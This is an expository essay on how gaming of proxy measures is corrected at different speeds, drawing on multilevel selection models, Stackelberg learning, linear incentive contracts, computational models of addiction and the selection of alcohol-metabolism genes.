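The threshold is easier to pass when members of a group restrain one another. If λ equals θ and nobody restrains anyone, the benefit of cooperating must be more than twice its cost. According to Cooney and colleagues, if cooperators recognise defectors half the time and refuse to help them, a benefit of about 1.33 times the cost is enough. This helps the case for the cascade, which relies on people close to the gaming acting before the market does.

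When competition between groups is weak, groups may also do better if cooperation demands less. Cooney and colleagues consider a game in which cooperators can vary their effort. Suppose that defectors make no effort, λ equals θ, and the best effort for the group is 5, which would bring each member 25. If cooperators make that effort, the temptation to shirk is so large that defectors take over and everyone ends up with nothing. If they make an effort of 2.5, cooperation survives and the average payoff is 12.5. A firm that can rarely check its staff might likewise get more from a modest target than from an ambitious one.

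### The shadow of lower-level selection

Unlimited competition between groups produces the best mix for a group when that mix is all cooperators. But some groups do best with a few defectors. In yeast, for example, some cells use their own resources to make an enzyme that breaks down sugar and others live off the result, and under certain conditions a mixed population grows best. Cooney found that groups that do best with some defectors always end up with fewer cooperators than would be best for them, however strong the competition between groups.

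Cooney and Mori give an example in which the best group has 75 per cent cooperators, but the population settles at about 50 per cent as λ grows without limit. This effect, which they call the shadow of lower-level selection, arises because defectors gain on cooperators inside every group, so a group with the ideal mix doesn't keep it. The groups that keep their cooperators longest are almost entirely cooperators, and the population depends on them to replace the groups that decline. In the long run, the population's average payoff can't exceed that of an all-cooperator group, which in this example is the same as the payoff of a group with 50 per cent cooperators.

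In this example, the shadow makes little difference to payoffs. The population gets 2.5 per member, only 2 or 3 per cent less than the ideal group's 2.56 or so. But when groups do best with an even mix, an all-cooperator group earns no more than an all-defector group, so there is no finite threshold, and cooperation dies out however strongly groups compete.

The result does not seem to depend on exactly how groups compete. In *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, Alexiou and Cooney (2024) modeled groups that compete in pairs, with the winner replacing the loser. They proved that defectors still take over when competition between groups is weak enough. Their simulations suggest, but do not prove, that the shadow remains however strong that competition becomes.

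Cooney and colleagues also consider finite populations of m groups with n members each, in which competition within groups is faster than competition between them. To sustain cooperation, the strength of selection among groups, relative to selection within them, must pass a threshold proportional to (n − 1)/(m − 2). Larger groups therefore make cooperation harder to sustain, and more groups make it easier. The threshold does not depend on how much faster the lower level is, probably because these individuals have only two strategies. Once defectors have taken over a group, more time gives its members nothing new to discover. Employees can keep discovering new tricks, so the threshold is a better guide to the difficulty of suppressing a known form of gaming than to the difficulty of keeping up with new ones.

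### When each fix creates an opening

In the review model, the salesperson can find new tricks, but closing one leaves her where she started. In practice, a correction changes what she can exploit. For example, leaving customers on hold didn't benefit any salesperson until the manager decided to count only calls longer than five minutes.

John and colleagues call this kind of arms race a *proxy treadmill*, a term the biologists McCoy and Haig introduced in 2020 for a conflict between mothers and embryos. Early in pregnancy, a mother's body once used luteinizing hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved chorionic gonadotropin, a hormone that mimics it. Over what appear to be several rounds, mothers came to require more of the signal and embryos to produce enormous amounts of it. Embryos also acquired mutations that changed the hormone's structure, some of which make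 it last longer in the blood and so raise its concentration further.

According to John and colleagues, such a contest may never reach a stable equilibrium. It raises the amount of the proxy everyone needs and makes the proxy more complicated. When school grades rose until they barely distinguished applicants, selectors added extracurricular activities. Universities that had relied on publication counts added newer measures of attention, and each new measure, or adjustment to an old one, can be manipulated in turn. Regulators and companies go through similar rounds, adding more rules each time.

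The case of mothers and embryos complicates the claim that correction fails because it comes too late. Both sides belong to the same species and evolve over the same generations, so neither has an obvious advantage in speed, yet the contest escalated anyway. A manager who reviews as fast as the salesperson adapts may therefore still face an endless series of tricks, though each would last a shorter time. John and colleagues add that some proxies instead inflate for a while and then stabilize, though they are less informative than before.

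In the review model, the effect of a fix depends on how it changes the time the salesperson needs to find a new trick. With weekly reviews that catch half of tricks, gaming is present 52 per cent of the time if she needs ten days. If each new rule gives her more to exploit and she needs only five days, the figure rises to 69 per cent. If the manager instead closes off a whole family of tricks at once, so that the next one takes twenty days to find, the figure falls to 35 per cent with the same weekly reviews.

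## The view that rules and foresight matter more than speed

So far the manager has only reacted to tricks that the salesperson has already found. But he could use his once-a-year decision to set a rule that makes the obvious tricks unprofitable. Suppose each sale earns the salesperson $100, and the manager announces that he will telephone one customer in ten and charge her $1,500 for any sale he finds she invented. An invented sale then brings in at most $100 and costs her $150 on average. Redoing this calculation every morning won't change the answer, so her speed gives her no advantage against this particular rule.

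### The slower side moves first

Game theorists call the player who commits first the *leader* and the one who then responds the *follower*. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) notes that a leader who commits to the right rule can guarantee a better result than it would get if both players moved at once.

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Tijana Zrnic and three colleagues argue that relative speed determines who leads. If one side updates hundreds of times between the other's moves, it has time to settle into its best response. The slower side is then the leader, because its opponent always adapts fully before its next move. A large speed ratio r therefore makes the higher level the leader.

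Their example is a spam filter. A company that leaves its filter unchanged for months is *proactive*. Spammers have time to find the emails that best get past it, so a sensible company chooses the filter with those emails in mind. A company that retrains its filter every few hours, while spammers rewrite their emails once a week, is *reactive*. An email that beats Monday morning's filter is of little use if the company has retrained the filter by that evening, so the spammers have to look for emails that will still get clicks after the filter adapts, and the company only has to respond.

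The first main theorem is that a proactive decision-maker, which updates slowly, and the people it judges converge on the outcome that is best for the decision-maker as leader. If the decision-maker is reactive and updates quickly, they converge on the outcome that is best for those people as leaders. Both results assume a large gap in speed and a single best response to any move. The result for the slow decision-maker also assumes that people do nearly as well as possible against a fixed rule, given enough time, and that the decision-maker's loss after they respond has a single valley, so that steps downhill lead to the lowest point. The result for the fast decision-maker also assumes that it finds its best response between any two of the people's moves, and that they learn to choose well in view of that response.

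The slow decision-maker doesn't need a theory of how people behave. It can make a small random change to its rule, wait for the response, and move towards whatever reduces its loss. But the theorem's bound on the average excess loss falls with the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many updates. A website could perhaps make that many, but a manager who revises the bonus scheme once a year, and reaches some level of excess loss after ten years, might need 160 years to halve it.

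In the second main theorem, the decision-maker and the people being judged both do at least as well when the decision-maker is the faster of the two, and in some cases both do strictly better. The theorem concerns logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. It assumes that people who belong in the "no" group can alter their recorded features, up to a fixed limit, to look better.

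A companion result for linear regression, which predicts a quantity instead of a yes or no, makes the reason easier to see. Suppose people can shift their features by up to 2 units, and the features' true effect has strength 1. If the decision-maker is slow, people shift by the full 2 units. The decision-maker foresees this and gives the features only a fifth of their true weight. People gain 0.4 in their predicted score, and the decision-maker has 0.4 in extra prediction error. If the decision-maker is fast, the prospect of quick correction limits people to a shift of 1 unit, because it would respond to a larger shift by discounting the features so heavily that they would gain less. They gain 0.5, and the extra error is only 0.25.

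Zrnic and colleagues checked the logistic result on simulated data. The slower side updated 50,000 times, and the faster side updated 100 or 200 times between each of those updates. When people could shift their features by 2 units, and 10 or 50 per cent of cases were genuine positives, both sides had lower losses if the decision-maker was fast. When 90 per cent of cases were genuine positives, or when the limit was 1 unit, it made no difference in the long run which side was faster. In a second version, people faced a penalty for altering their features instead of a limit. Both sides again did better with a fast decision-maker when the penalty was small, and the difference shrank as the penalty grew.

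Speed can also be a weakness. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who switched off the app together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then came back. The drivers led by exploiting how quickly the algorithm followed. People may also be able to choose their speed. If both sides want to lead, each may wait for the other to settle, and perhaps neither ever moves.

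### What a slow leader has to know

Moving slowly makes a manager the leader, but he gains from leading only if he can anticipate or learn how the salesperson will respond. A manager who announces a bonus without considering that response is still leading, but doing it badly.

Gaming is hard to anticipate because companies hire salespeople for knowing more about selling than managers do, and that knowledge helps them find tricks no manager has thought of. Hiring a former salesperson to design the scheme narrows the gap in knowledge, at least until that person's experience goes out of date.

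A salesperson may mislead a manager who tries to learn from her responses. For example, she might sell less than she could during a trial of a stricter bonus so that he abandons it. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) gives a small example in which a follower tricks the leader into preferring the second of two possible moves, by responding so that the leader comes to value the first at 0.1 and the second at 0.2.

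Haghtalab and colleagues offer the best formal argument for slowness as such. A follower will give up something now to mislead the leader only if the leader will act on it while she still cares. Let γ be the value she puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, and let D be the number of rounds the leader waits before using what it has seen. If each round pays between 0 and 1, the most she will sacrifice in any round is

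ε = γ^D / (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and the leader waits 10 rounds, ε is about 3.5, which is more than the follower can gain in a single round, so the delay offers no protection. If the leader waits 50 rounds, ε falls to about 0.05, and the follower has almost nothing to gain by misleading the leader. A longer delay also means the leader keeps a poor rule for longer. But in the application to pricing, the total loss over N rounds grows roughly as the square root of N plus a fixed amount that depends on the buyer's patience, so the extra loss matters little in a long relationship. Patient followers require longer delays, so an employee who plans to stay for thirty years is a harder case than a customer who may never come back.

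All this protects only the leader's information. A follower who isn't misleading anyone does what is best for her under the current rule, which may be to game it. Waiting helps the manager see how people game a rule, but he still has to write a better one.

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that a leader can gain from learning even when the follower is fully strategic and plans ahead, if results are judged on average instead of in the worst case. An older result about pricing had suggested that a leader can't learn effectively from such a follower, so many researchers assumed some limit on how strategic the follower could be.

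A leader may not have to learn at all. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) studied an employer who pays for each success and a worker who gradually learns how much effort is worthwhile. The employer can offer the best one-off contract every time and earn essentially as much as they would with a worker who calculated perfectly from the start.

An employer who knows how the worker learns can do better still. In their example, the worker can idle, make a moderate effort that costs him 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or make a full effort that costs 1/2 and always succeeds. A success is worth 1 to the employer, and the best fixed payment leaves her 1/3 per round. If she instead pays slightly more than 2/3 per success for the first half of the job and nothing afterwards, a worker who judges each option by its total payoff so far will make a full effort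 while he is paid, then drop to moderate effort and keep working unpaid until the end. This raises the employer's average to 5/12 per round, even though she changes the payment rule only once and the worker adapts every round.

The advantage shrinks sharply if she is unsure how long the job will last, and it disappears against a worker who uses a more sophisticated learning method. In this model, success is also the goal itself, so the worker has no proxy to game.

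### Whether natural selection can lead

The trial-and-error method in the first theorem requires no foresight, only that each version of the rule face a follower who has already adapted. Natural selection cannot predict how animals will respond to a new reward, but it roughly meets this condition, because the number of offspring an animal leaves depends partly on what it learned during its life. If a taste leads young animals into harmful habits, the genes for it become rarer without anyone predicting the habits.

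In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) treat selection formally as a learning process. They measure its inefficiency by *regret*, the fitness a lineage loses while acquiring information, compared with a lineage that already has it. They show that selection is asymptotically optimal for the basic problem that evolving populations face, meaning it performs as well as possible given enough time. This is reassuring about the long run, but any gaming that continues while selection catches up would count towards the regret.

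Selection can also produce something that looks like preparation. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett and colleagues (2025) studied lineages of bacteria that had to switch back and forth between two forms by mutation. Lineages that failed to switch went extinct, and only those that could mutate both ways became established (ESPCI, *When Evolution Learns to Evolve*). Some lineages evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times faster than in the original bacteria (Max Planck Society, *Adaptation with foresight*). This let them switch quickly in both directions.

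But the bacteria faced the same two demands repeatedly. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* reports experiments in which this kind of readiness evolved most easily when the environment switched between two predictable states about every 30 generations. *The variability of evolvability* adds that whether and how it evolved varied widely, and that the pattern of selection alone did not predict it. So a process without foresight can sometimes prepare a species for a recurring trick, but not for one that first appears within a single animal's life. A person drafting a bonus scheme, however, can rule out a trick that nobody has tried yet.

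### A rule that leaves less to exploit

The drafter does not have to list every trick, because some rules give people less to exploit than others. Compare a bonus of $10,000 for reaching 100 sales in a year with a payment of $100 per sale. Both pay $10,000 for exactly 100 sales. It is the last week of December, and a customer who plans to buy in January would sign now if the salesperson asked. What the early signature is worth to her depends on how many sales she already has:

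| Sales so far | $10,000 bonus: extra pay this year | $100 per sale: extra pay this year | $100 per sale: net gain over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 99 | $10,000 | $100 | $0 |
| 130 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

Under the bonus, a seller at 99 would happily give the customer a $1,000 discount at the company's expense to sign a week early. She will have one sale fewer next year, but that matters to her only if it leaves her just short of 100 again. Sellers at 60 and 130 are tempted to do the opposite and hold December sales back to get a head start on next year's target. Economists have found such shifting in real firms. If the company instead paid $100 per sale, moving a sale from January to December would gain any of the three $100 now and lose her $100 in January, so her only reason to do it would be to get the money slightly sooner.

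This works only while the rate stays the same. If the manager has announced a cut to $80 in January, every sale she pulls forward earns her an extra $20. Frequent changes to the rate would bring the timing game back, so a manager who rarely changes the rule has an advantage in this respect.

Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, proved that under certain conditions the linear rule is the best available. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes the simplest version. A salesperson makes one sale or none in each period. Before each period she sees her whole record so far and chooses how hard to work. At the end, the employer may pay her by any formula based on that record, including the order of her sales. The best formula is a base payment plus the same bonus for every sale, whenever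 she made it.

The argument relies heavily on two assumptions. Her attitude to a given gamble must not depend on how much she has already earned, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. Her effort must also have a cost equivalent to money, such as income she could have earned elsewhere. She then faces the same choice after a good month as after a bad one, so the best incentive for the next period is also the same. Using the same bonus scheme in every period makes her total pay rise in a straight line with her performance. If a bad month made her more cautious, the best bonus might depend on her record.

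In a continuous-time version, her effort controls the average rate at which sales accumulate, and random fluctuations of constant strength push the total up and down. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the result partly to the many ways she can vary her effort over time, which would let her exploit a more complicated formula. In *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, Edmans and Gabaix (2009) obtained similarly simple contracts without the assumption about risk by supposing that the worker sees each period's luck before choosing her effort.

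*Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) reviews a later result by the economist Gabriel Carroll that bears more directly on foresight. If an employer knows only some of the actions a worker could take, and wants the rule that guarantees the most whatever the other actions turn out to be, a linear rule is again the best.

For example, suppose the worker receives half the profit, and the employer knows of one way of working that yields a profit of 100 and costs the worker 20 in effort. This leaves her with 50 − 20 = 30. She will choose another way only if it also leaves her with at least 30, so her half of the profit must be at least 30. The employer keeps the other half, and so also gets at least 30, even without knowing what the alternative is.

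But this guarantee requires paying her a share of the goal itself. If she receives half of a *measured* profit that she can inflate, measured profit will still be at least 60, but real profit may be zero.

### What linear pay does not prevent

Holmström states that "Linear schemes are robust to gaming", but by gaming he means shifting effort and sales over time. Under a linear scheme, a faked sale still earns $100 whether the salesperson already has 60, 99 or 130 sales. The same lecture includes a model of this problem, in which an employer pays for a total that workers can raise either by real work or by manipulation.

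Suppose a worker does e units of real work and f units of faking, at personal costs of e²/2 and f²/2. The employer sees only the total, e + f, and pays α per unit, but only real work has value, at 1 per unit. The worker chooses e = f = α, and the combined gain of worker and employer is α − α². At α = 1 the gain is zero, because the cost of faking cancels the net benefit of the real work. The best rate is α = 1/2, which gives a gain of 0.25. Half of the measured output is fake at either rate, so weaker incentives reduce the amount of faking but not its share.

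Faster measurement does not solve the problem of gaming. At the American bank Wells Fargo, some managers met their sales goals by opening accounts without the customers' knowledge, and Holmström notes that the bank measured branch managers' performance daily. Paying a fixed amount per account instead would have removed the pressure to reach a particular number, but managers would still have earned as much for a fake account as for a real one.

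### Fast regulators and missing options

A slow higher level can delegate correction to something faster, as when a board that meets once a year appoints a clerk to call customers every day. The higher level can also remove the harmful option. If the payroll system counts a sale only once the customer's money has arrived, a salesperson gains nothing by entering an invented name. Holmström points out that firms have many such tools, including job design and work rules, and gives this as one reason most employees receive fixed pay.

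Natural selection has also produced fast regulators. The genes behind the immune system change over many generations, but the system itself responds within days to microbes that evolve much faster than their hosts. Learning is another fast regulator. What animals learn can affect which genes later spread, which biologists call the Baldwin effect.

Coalitional Darwinism, a theory still in draft in 2026, applies similar reasoning to the origin of organisms. It starts with groups of replicators, which are things that copy themselves, such as genes or cells. Cheats spread within these groups as defectors do in Cooney's models. Given enough time, selection may favour groups that keep outsiders out, police the cheats that arise by mutation, and suppress competition among their members until they can reproduce only together. The group's own policing then catches cheats, so selection among groups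 no longer has to catch each one. In the extreme case, members lose the ability to cheat.

A toy example shows how a slow process could favour the loss of an option. In each generation, a tribe living in one place has a 99% chance of growing tenfold and a 1% chance of being wiped out. A tribe living in a second place always grows by 10%. Tribes in the riskier place flourish for dozens of generations, but fewer than one in a hundred lasts for 500. Over periods that long, selection favours lineages that never move there, provided the faster-growing tribes have not crowded them out first. The draft contains toy models and biological illustrations but no direct test, and it claims only that such effects are possible in principle.

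Even on this theory, policing would not stop all cheating. Chance outweighs any harm to a group's fitness that is smaller than roughly one divided by the number of groups. With 10,000 groups, a cheat that reduces its group's fitness by less than one part in 10,000 can persist.

A company that appoints a regulator creates another lower level. If the board judges the clerk by how many customers she phones, she has the same reason to keep her calls short as the salesperson had.

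### What a sturdier rule is worth

Suppose better rules and daily checks together raise the average time a salesperson needs to find a trick from 10 days to 1,000. In the review-interval model, with a yearly review that catches half of tricks, gaming is then present about 36 per cent of the time instead of 99 per cent. The manager would have to review her work every 3.65 days to get the same result without these changes.

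For a given rate of detection, the model depends only on the speed ratio, so making tricks take a hundred times as long to find has the same effect as reviewing a hundred times as often. This suggests that a good rule can substitute for speed, and will often take less work because the manager writes it once, but it doesn't show that rules matter more than speed.

The figure of 1,000 days is an assumption, and it depends as much on who is searching as on the rule. If the salesperson learns to search ten times as fast, gaming is present about 86 per cent of the time under the yearly review.

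## Evidence from evolution, learning and addiction

In animals that learn, the proxy is the brain's reward signal, which makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever triggered it. An animal can find a new way to trigger that signal in an afternoon, long before natural selection could change what triggers it.

Addictive drugs are the best-studied way of raising this proxy without the benefit it normally tracks. Nesse and Berridge argued in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (1997) that drugs which produce good feelings give "a false signal of a fitness benefit". The signal can keep people taking a drug after the drug has stopped giving them pleasure, because wanting and liking depend on partly separate mechanisms. Nesse and Berridge thought people were vulnerable because pure drugs and direct routes into the body, such as injection, are evolutionarily new.

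### How a drug inflates a learned value

The neuroscientist A. David Redish turned this idea into a model of learning in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). The model starts from a finding about dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Dopamine cells fire in a burst when an animal gets a reward it did not expect. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead. Many researchers concluded that dopamine signals an error, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected.

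Leaving out delays and later events, let V be the value the animal has learned to expect, R the reward it gets, and η its learning rate. After each reward,

error = R − V, and V increases by η × error.

If food is worth 1, V climbs towards 1 and the error shrinks to zero, so learning stops. Redish assumed that a drug also releases an amount of dopamine D directly, whatever the animal expected. The error then becomes

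error = the larger of (R − V + D) and D.

The error signal can never fall below D, so V never stops rising. In one of his simulations, R was 1 and D was 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1, V passes 1 after about 36 doses and then gains 0.0025 with each further dose. After 400 more doses, V is about 2, although the reward is still 1. The error signal would normally correct an overestimate, but here the drug acts on that signal.

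Redish did not believe that the value rises for ever, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1 per cent less effective after each dose, all values stayed finite and the simulated animals behaved much the same.

Early tests did not support the model. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model predicts that the remaining lever should still gain value, because every dose adds some, but the results did not fit this prediction.

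Another prediction concerned blocking. If a light already predicts food and an experimenter adds a tone, animals learn little about the tone because the food causes no error. A drug should always cause an error, so animals given a drug instead of food should learn about the tone. Early experiments did not find this. A later experiment with nicotine looked separately at the rats that responded to it most strongly, and these rats did learn about the added cue. The same rats showed normal blocking with food, which makes the result harder to dismiss as an attempt to rescue the theory by looking for a subgroup after a failed test. The result also fits the fact that most people who take drugs do not become addicted.

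Because the error can't fall below D, the model also wrongly predicts that harm immediately following a dose will never put an animal off, even at the start. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* points out that in experiments animals ignore such harm only after long use, and offers a model with several levels inside the brain. Early on, the more abstract levels control drug-seeking, and punishment quickly lowers the value they assign to the drug, so the animal stops before a strong preference can form at the lower levels. After long use, the same punishment comes too late. If that is right, whether even a check inside a single brain works depends on when the harm arrives.

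### Whose goal the drug defeats

The psychiatrist George Ainslie goes further in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024), a commentary on the article by John and colleagues. He argues that selection is too slow to set anyone's goals within a lifetime, so reward has to set them. Selection shaped the reward system, but people now pursue welfare as they experience it, which can even conflict with reproduction. He gives the example of birth control, which can improve people's lives while reducing the number of children they have.

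This makes it harder to say what is wrong with addiction. If reward sets the goal and a drug is rewarding, the addict seems to be achieving the goal. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy defended a similar view in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, users weigh present pleasure against future harm, and each dose makes the next one more valuable. Some people can become addicted while choosing what is best by their own preferences. John and colleagues object that if we count whatever an addict does as the addict's preference, we have assumed that the brain's proxy cannot fail.

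An animal's behaviour can also reveal different preferences in different tests. In one kind of experiment, rats must press a lever once for the first reward, twice for the second, then four times, eight times and so on. They will press more times for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharin. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let rats choose between a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever, they reliably chose saccharin. Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision-making systems, which value cocaine differently.

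He originally hoped to use addicts' responses to price to test his model against Becker and Murphy's. In 2004 he wrote that Becker and Murphy's rational addicts should respond to the price of a drug much as they do to the price of other goods, while his model predicts that addicts respond less and less as use continues. By 2021 he was writing that Becker and Murphy's theory also has addicts growing less sensitive to price, so this test may not distinguish the two.

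Ainslie's own answer is that an addictive preference is temporary. People and other animals tend to value a reward of size A after a delay of d at roughly A/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a smoker can choose between a cigarette worth 50 and a benefit worth 100 that arrives three days later. Ten days before she could have the cigarette, she values it at 50/11, or about 4.5, and the benefit at 100/14, or about 7.1, so she plans not to smoke. When the cigarette is in her hand, she values it at 50 and the benefit at only 25, so she smokes. Afterwards she may regret it. For Ainslie, a goal is something that persists through these reversals. An addict whose preference never reversed would differ from anyone else with a strong taste only in the eventual effect on reproduction.

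That gives a person a standard for correcting her own behaviour without waiting for selection. She can commit herself in advance, for example by leaving her money at home, because she can predict what she will want later. Redish also reports that people who vividly imagine specific future events discount the future less and use fewer drugs, though it isn't clear that the first change causes the second. Legal and social limits work on a similar timescale. A government can raise the tax on cigarettes within a year, and drug use falls when prices rise, though less among heavily addicted people. These faster regulators limit most of the damage while genes change, if they change at all.

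### How long a genetic correction would take

Natural selection changes the frequency of gene variants in people from one generation to the next, usually by very little. Suppose a gene variant protects against a drug and gives its carriers a proportional advantage s in surviving offspring. Let p be the variant's share of all copies of the gene in the population. In each generation the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of about 1 + s. If s is 0.01, one generation takes the variant from 1 per cent of copies to about 1.01 per cent.

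Getting from 1 per cent to 50 per cent means raising the odds from 1/99 to 1, a factor of 99. This takes about ln(99)/s generations:

| Advantage (s) | Generations from 1% to 50% | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 115,000 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 11,500 |
| 0.05 | 92 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 1,150 |

For comparison, *Positive selection acts on regulatory genetic variants in populations of European ancestry* cites an estimated selection strength of 0.016 for the variant that lets many European adults digest milk, one of the best-known cases of recent human evolution. At that strength, the same change takes about 7,100 years.

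The table understates how long selection takes to spread a new mutation, because it starts at a frequency of 1 per cent. A new mutation starts as a single copy, and in a population of 10,000 people it needs more than twice as long to reach one half. Most new mutations never get that far. By a standard approximation, even one with an advantage of 1 per cent has about a 98 per cent chance of being lost early through bad luck.

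### Signs of catching up with alcohol

Ainslie suggests that selection may already be correcting the attraction of alcohol in some populations. The usual candidates are variants of two genes that control how the body breaks down alcohol. The ADH1B enzyme turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and the ALDH2 enzyme clears the acetaldehyde away. If the first enzyme works faster or the second works slower, acetaldehyde can build up, which makes the face flush and drinking unpleasant. Doctors use the drug disulfiram to produce the same effect in patients trying not to relapse. A variant with this effect would correct the proxy itself, because drinking would bring punishment along with the reward.

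In *The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2010) tested 2,275 people from 38 populations for a variant of the ADH1B gene that breaks down alcohol up to 100 times faster. The variant made up 98.5 per cent of copies of the gene in a sample from Zhejiang, in south-eastern China, but about 14 per cent among Tibetans. Across 14 regions of China, it was more common where rice farming was older, with a correlation of 0.77. Rice farming began about 10,000 years ago, and people in China were fermenting rice by about 9,000 years ago. The researchers therefore propose that drinking drove the variant's spread.

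The variant's age is less certain than their estimate of 7,000 to 10,000 years suggests. Genetic markers on one side of the variant gave an average age of about 8,600 years, but markers on the other side gave about 162,000. They rejected the older date because DNA on that side rarely recombines, which makes the method unreliable there. Their argument is reasonable, but the match with rice depends on it. Two markers of another type gave 9,200 and 5,500 years.

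The variant now makes up about two-thirds of copies of the gene among Han Chinese. If the younger date is right, reaching that share from 1 per cent in 8,600 years would roughly require an s of about 0.015, while starting from a single copy in a population of 10,000 people would require about 0.03. Peter, Huerta-Sanchez and Nielsen (2012), in *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation*, found that the variant probably spread from a new mutation, which favours the higher figure. Either would be strong selection by human standards, but people would still have been drinking for thousands of years before most of them had much protection.

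It is much less clear that alcoholism was the cause. *Recent Selection on a Class I ADH Locus Distinguishes Southwest Asian Populations* presents evidence that selection favoured the same variant separately in Southwest Asia, perhaps also around the start of farming. According to the paper, the variant protects people against alcoholism today, but this protection by itself is unlikely to have been the selective factor, and the actual cause remains unknown. Farming changed people's diets and the diseases they caught as well as what they drank, so a correlation with rice can't show that alcohol drove the selection. Migrating farmers may also have carried the variant with them, which would strengthen the correlation.

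The evidence on ALDH2 is even harder to interpret. The study of European populations concerns variants that affect how active the gene is, not the well-known East Asian variant that causes flushing. It estimates an s of 0.1 and an age of 2,600 to 4,500 years for three of these variants, but for most of the others, two dating methods disagree by thousands of years. Selection also can't have stayed at 0.1 for the whole period since farming reached Europe. The variants already made up 8 to 25 per cent of copies among early farmers and people of steppe ancestry. A 10 per cent advantage would have taken them from 8 per cent to one half in about 600 years, and well beyond that by now. Today they stand at just under one half.

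So the alcohol genes fit the idea that selection catches up over several thousand years, but they don't establish it. Even if they did, they would show it for only one drug. *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making* (Sacco, 2024) points to the mass production and marketing of goods that exploit the brain's reward system. A company can change such a product many times within one human generation, and a gene that makes alcohol unpleasant doesn't protect people against the next product.

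### Whether drugs are really new

Nesse and Berridge's explanation assumes that people have not had long to adapt. They accepted that hundreds of generations of exposure would probably have produced resistance. This agrees with the table for advantages of about 1 to 5 per cent. Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008), in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, argue that our ancestors had far longer than that.

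Plants make nicotine, cocaine and morphine as poisons to deter the animals that eat them. In a field experiment, tobacco plants altered to produce less nicotine lost three times as much leaf to herbivores as unaltered plants. Animals evolved liver enzymes to break such poisons down, and humans still have working versions. Sullivan and colleagues cite a survey of 11 of these enzyme genes in 93 people. The ratio of genetic differences that change the protein to those that do not was 0.27, and below 0.1 for four important enzymes. Without selection it would be close to 1, so selection has been removing versions that work badly.

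Sullivan and colleagues also doubt that drugs initially send a false signal of benefit. First-time smokers usually feel sick, which is an accurate warning. Very pleasurable drugs such as heroin may be an evolutionary novelty, but few people take them. In a 2004 American survey, 0.2 per cent of people had used heroin in the past year, while 34 per cent had used tobacco. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved to seek out some plant poisons because these harm parasites more than people. Farmers still use tobacco to treat worms in livestock.

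The enzymes are good evidence of long exposure to plant poisons but weaker evidence about addiction, because clearing nicotine faster in the liver doesn't change how the brain values the nicotine that reaches it. Sullivan and colleagues address only why people start using drugs, not why they become dependent. The parasite hypothesis is testable, but they knew of no quantitative studies of how well nicotine works against worms in people.

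If humans have been exposed to drugs for a long time, then either drug use once brought a real benefit, in which case it was not gaming when the taste for it evolved, or selection has had a very long time to act and has still left many people open to addiction. The second possibility is stronger evidence against the idea that slow selection eventually corrects gaming than the novelty account is, because the novelty account can explain the failure by a lack of time. *Explaining Human Recreational Use of 'pesticides'* quotes a version of the novelty account in which addiction depends largely on the control of fire, the hypodermic syringe, and the cork and bottle. These inventions differ greatly in age, so people have probably had much longer to adapt to some than to others.

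### How learning changes selection

Learning affects which animals have offspring, so it can speed selection up or slow it down. So far, we have treated the speed of selection as fixed.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan gave the classic demonstration of the first effect in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). They simulated organisms with 20 switches in their brains, where only one of about a million combinations of settings did any good. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct switches is no better off than one with none, so selection cannot favour getting closer. In the simulation, genes fixed some switches and left others open, and each organism had up to 1,000 random tries at setting the open ones. Organisms born with more correct switches now tended to find the right combination sooner and leave more offspring. In a population of 1,000, the wrong inherited settings soon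 almost disappeared.

This is the Baldwin effect in its helpful form. But many switches stayed open to learning. An organism with five open switches has only 32 combinations to try, so it finds the right one early in life, and inheriting those last settings would add very little advantage. When learning makes up for a genetic weakness, selection has less to act on, which biologists call the *hiding effect*.

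In *The Influence of Learning on Evolution* (2009), Ingo Paenke, Tadeusz Kawecki and Bernhard Sendhoff showed that learning speeds evolution up if genotypes that are already fitter gain proportionally more fitness from it, and slows evolution down if less fit genotypes gain proportionally more. Their proof assumes that fitness only rises, or only falls, across the range of genotypes in the population.

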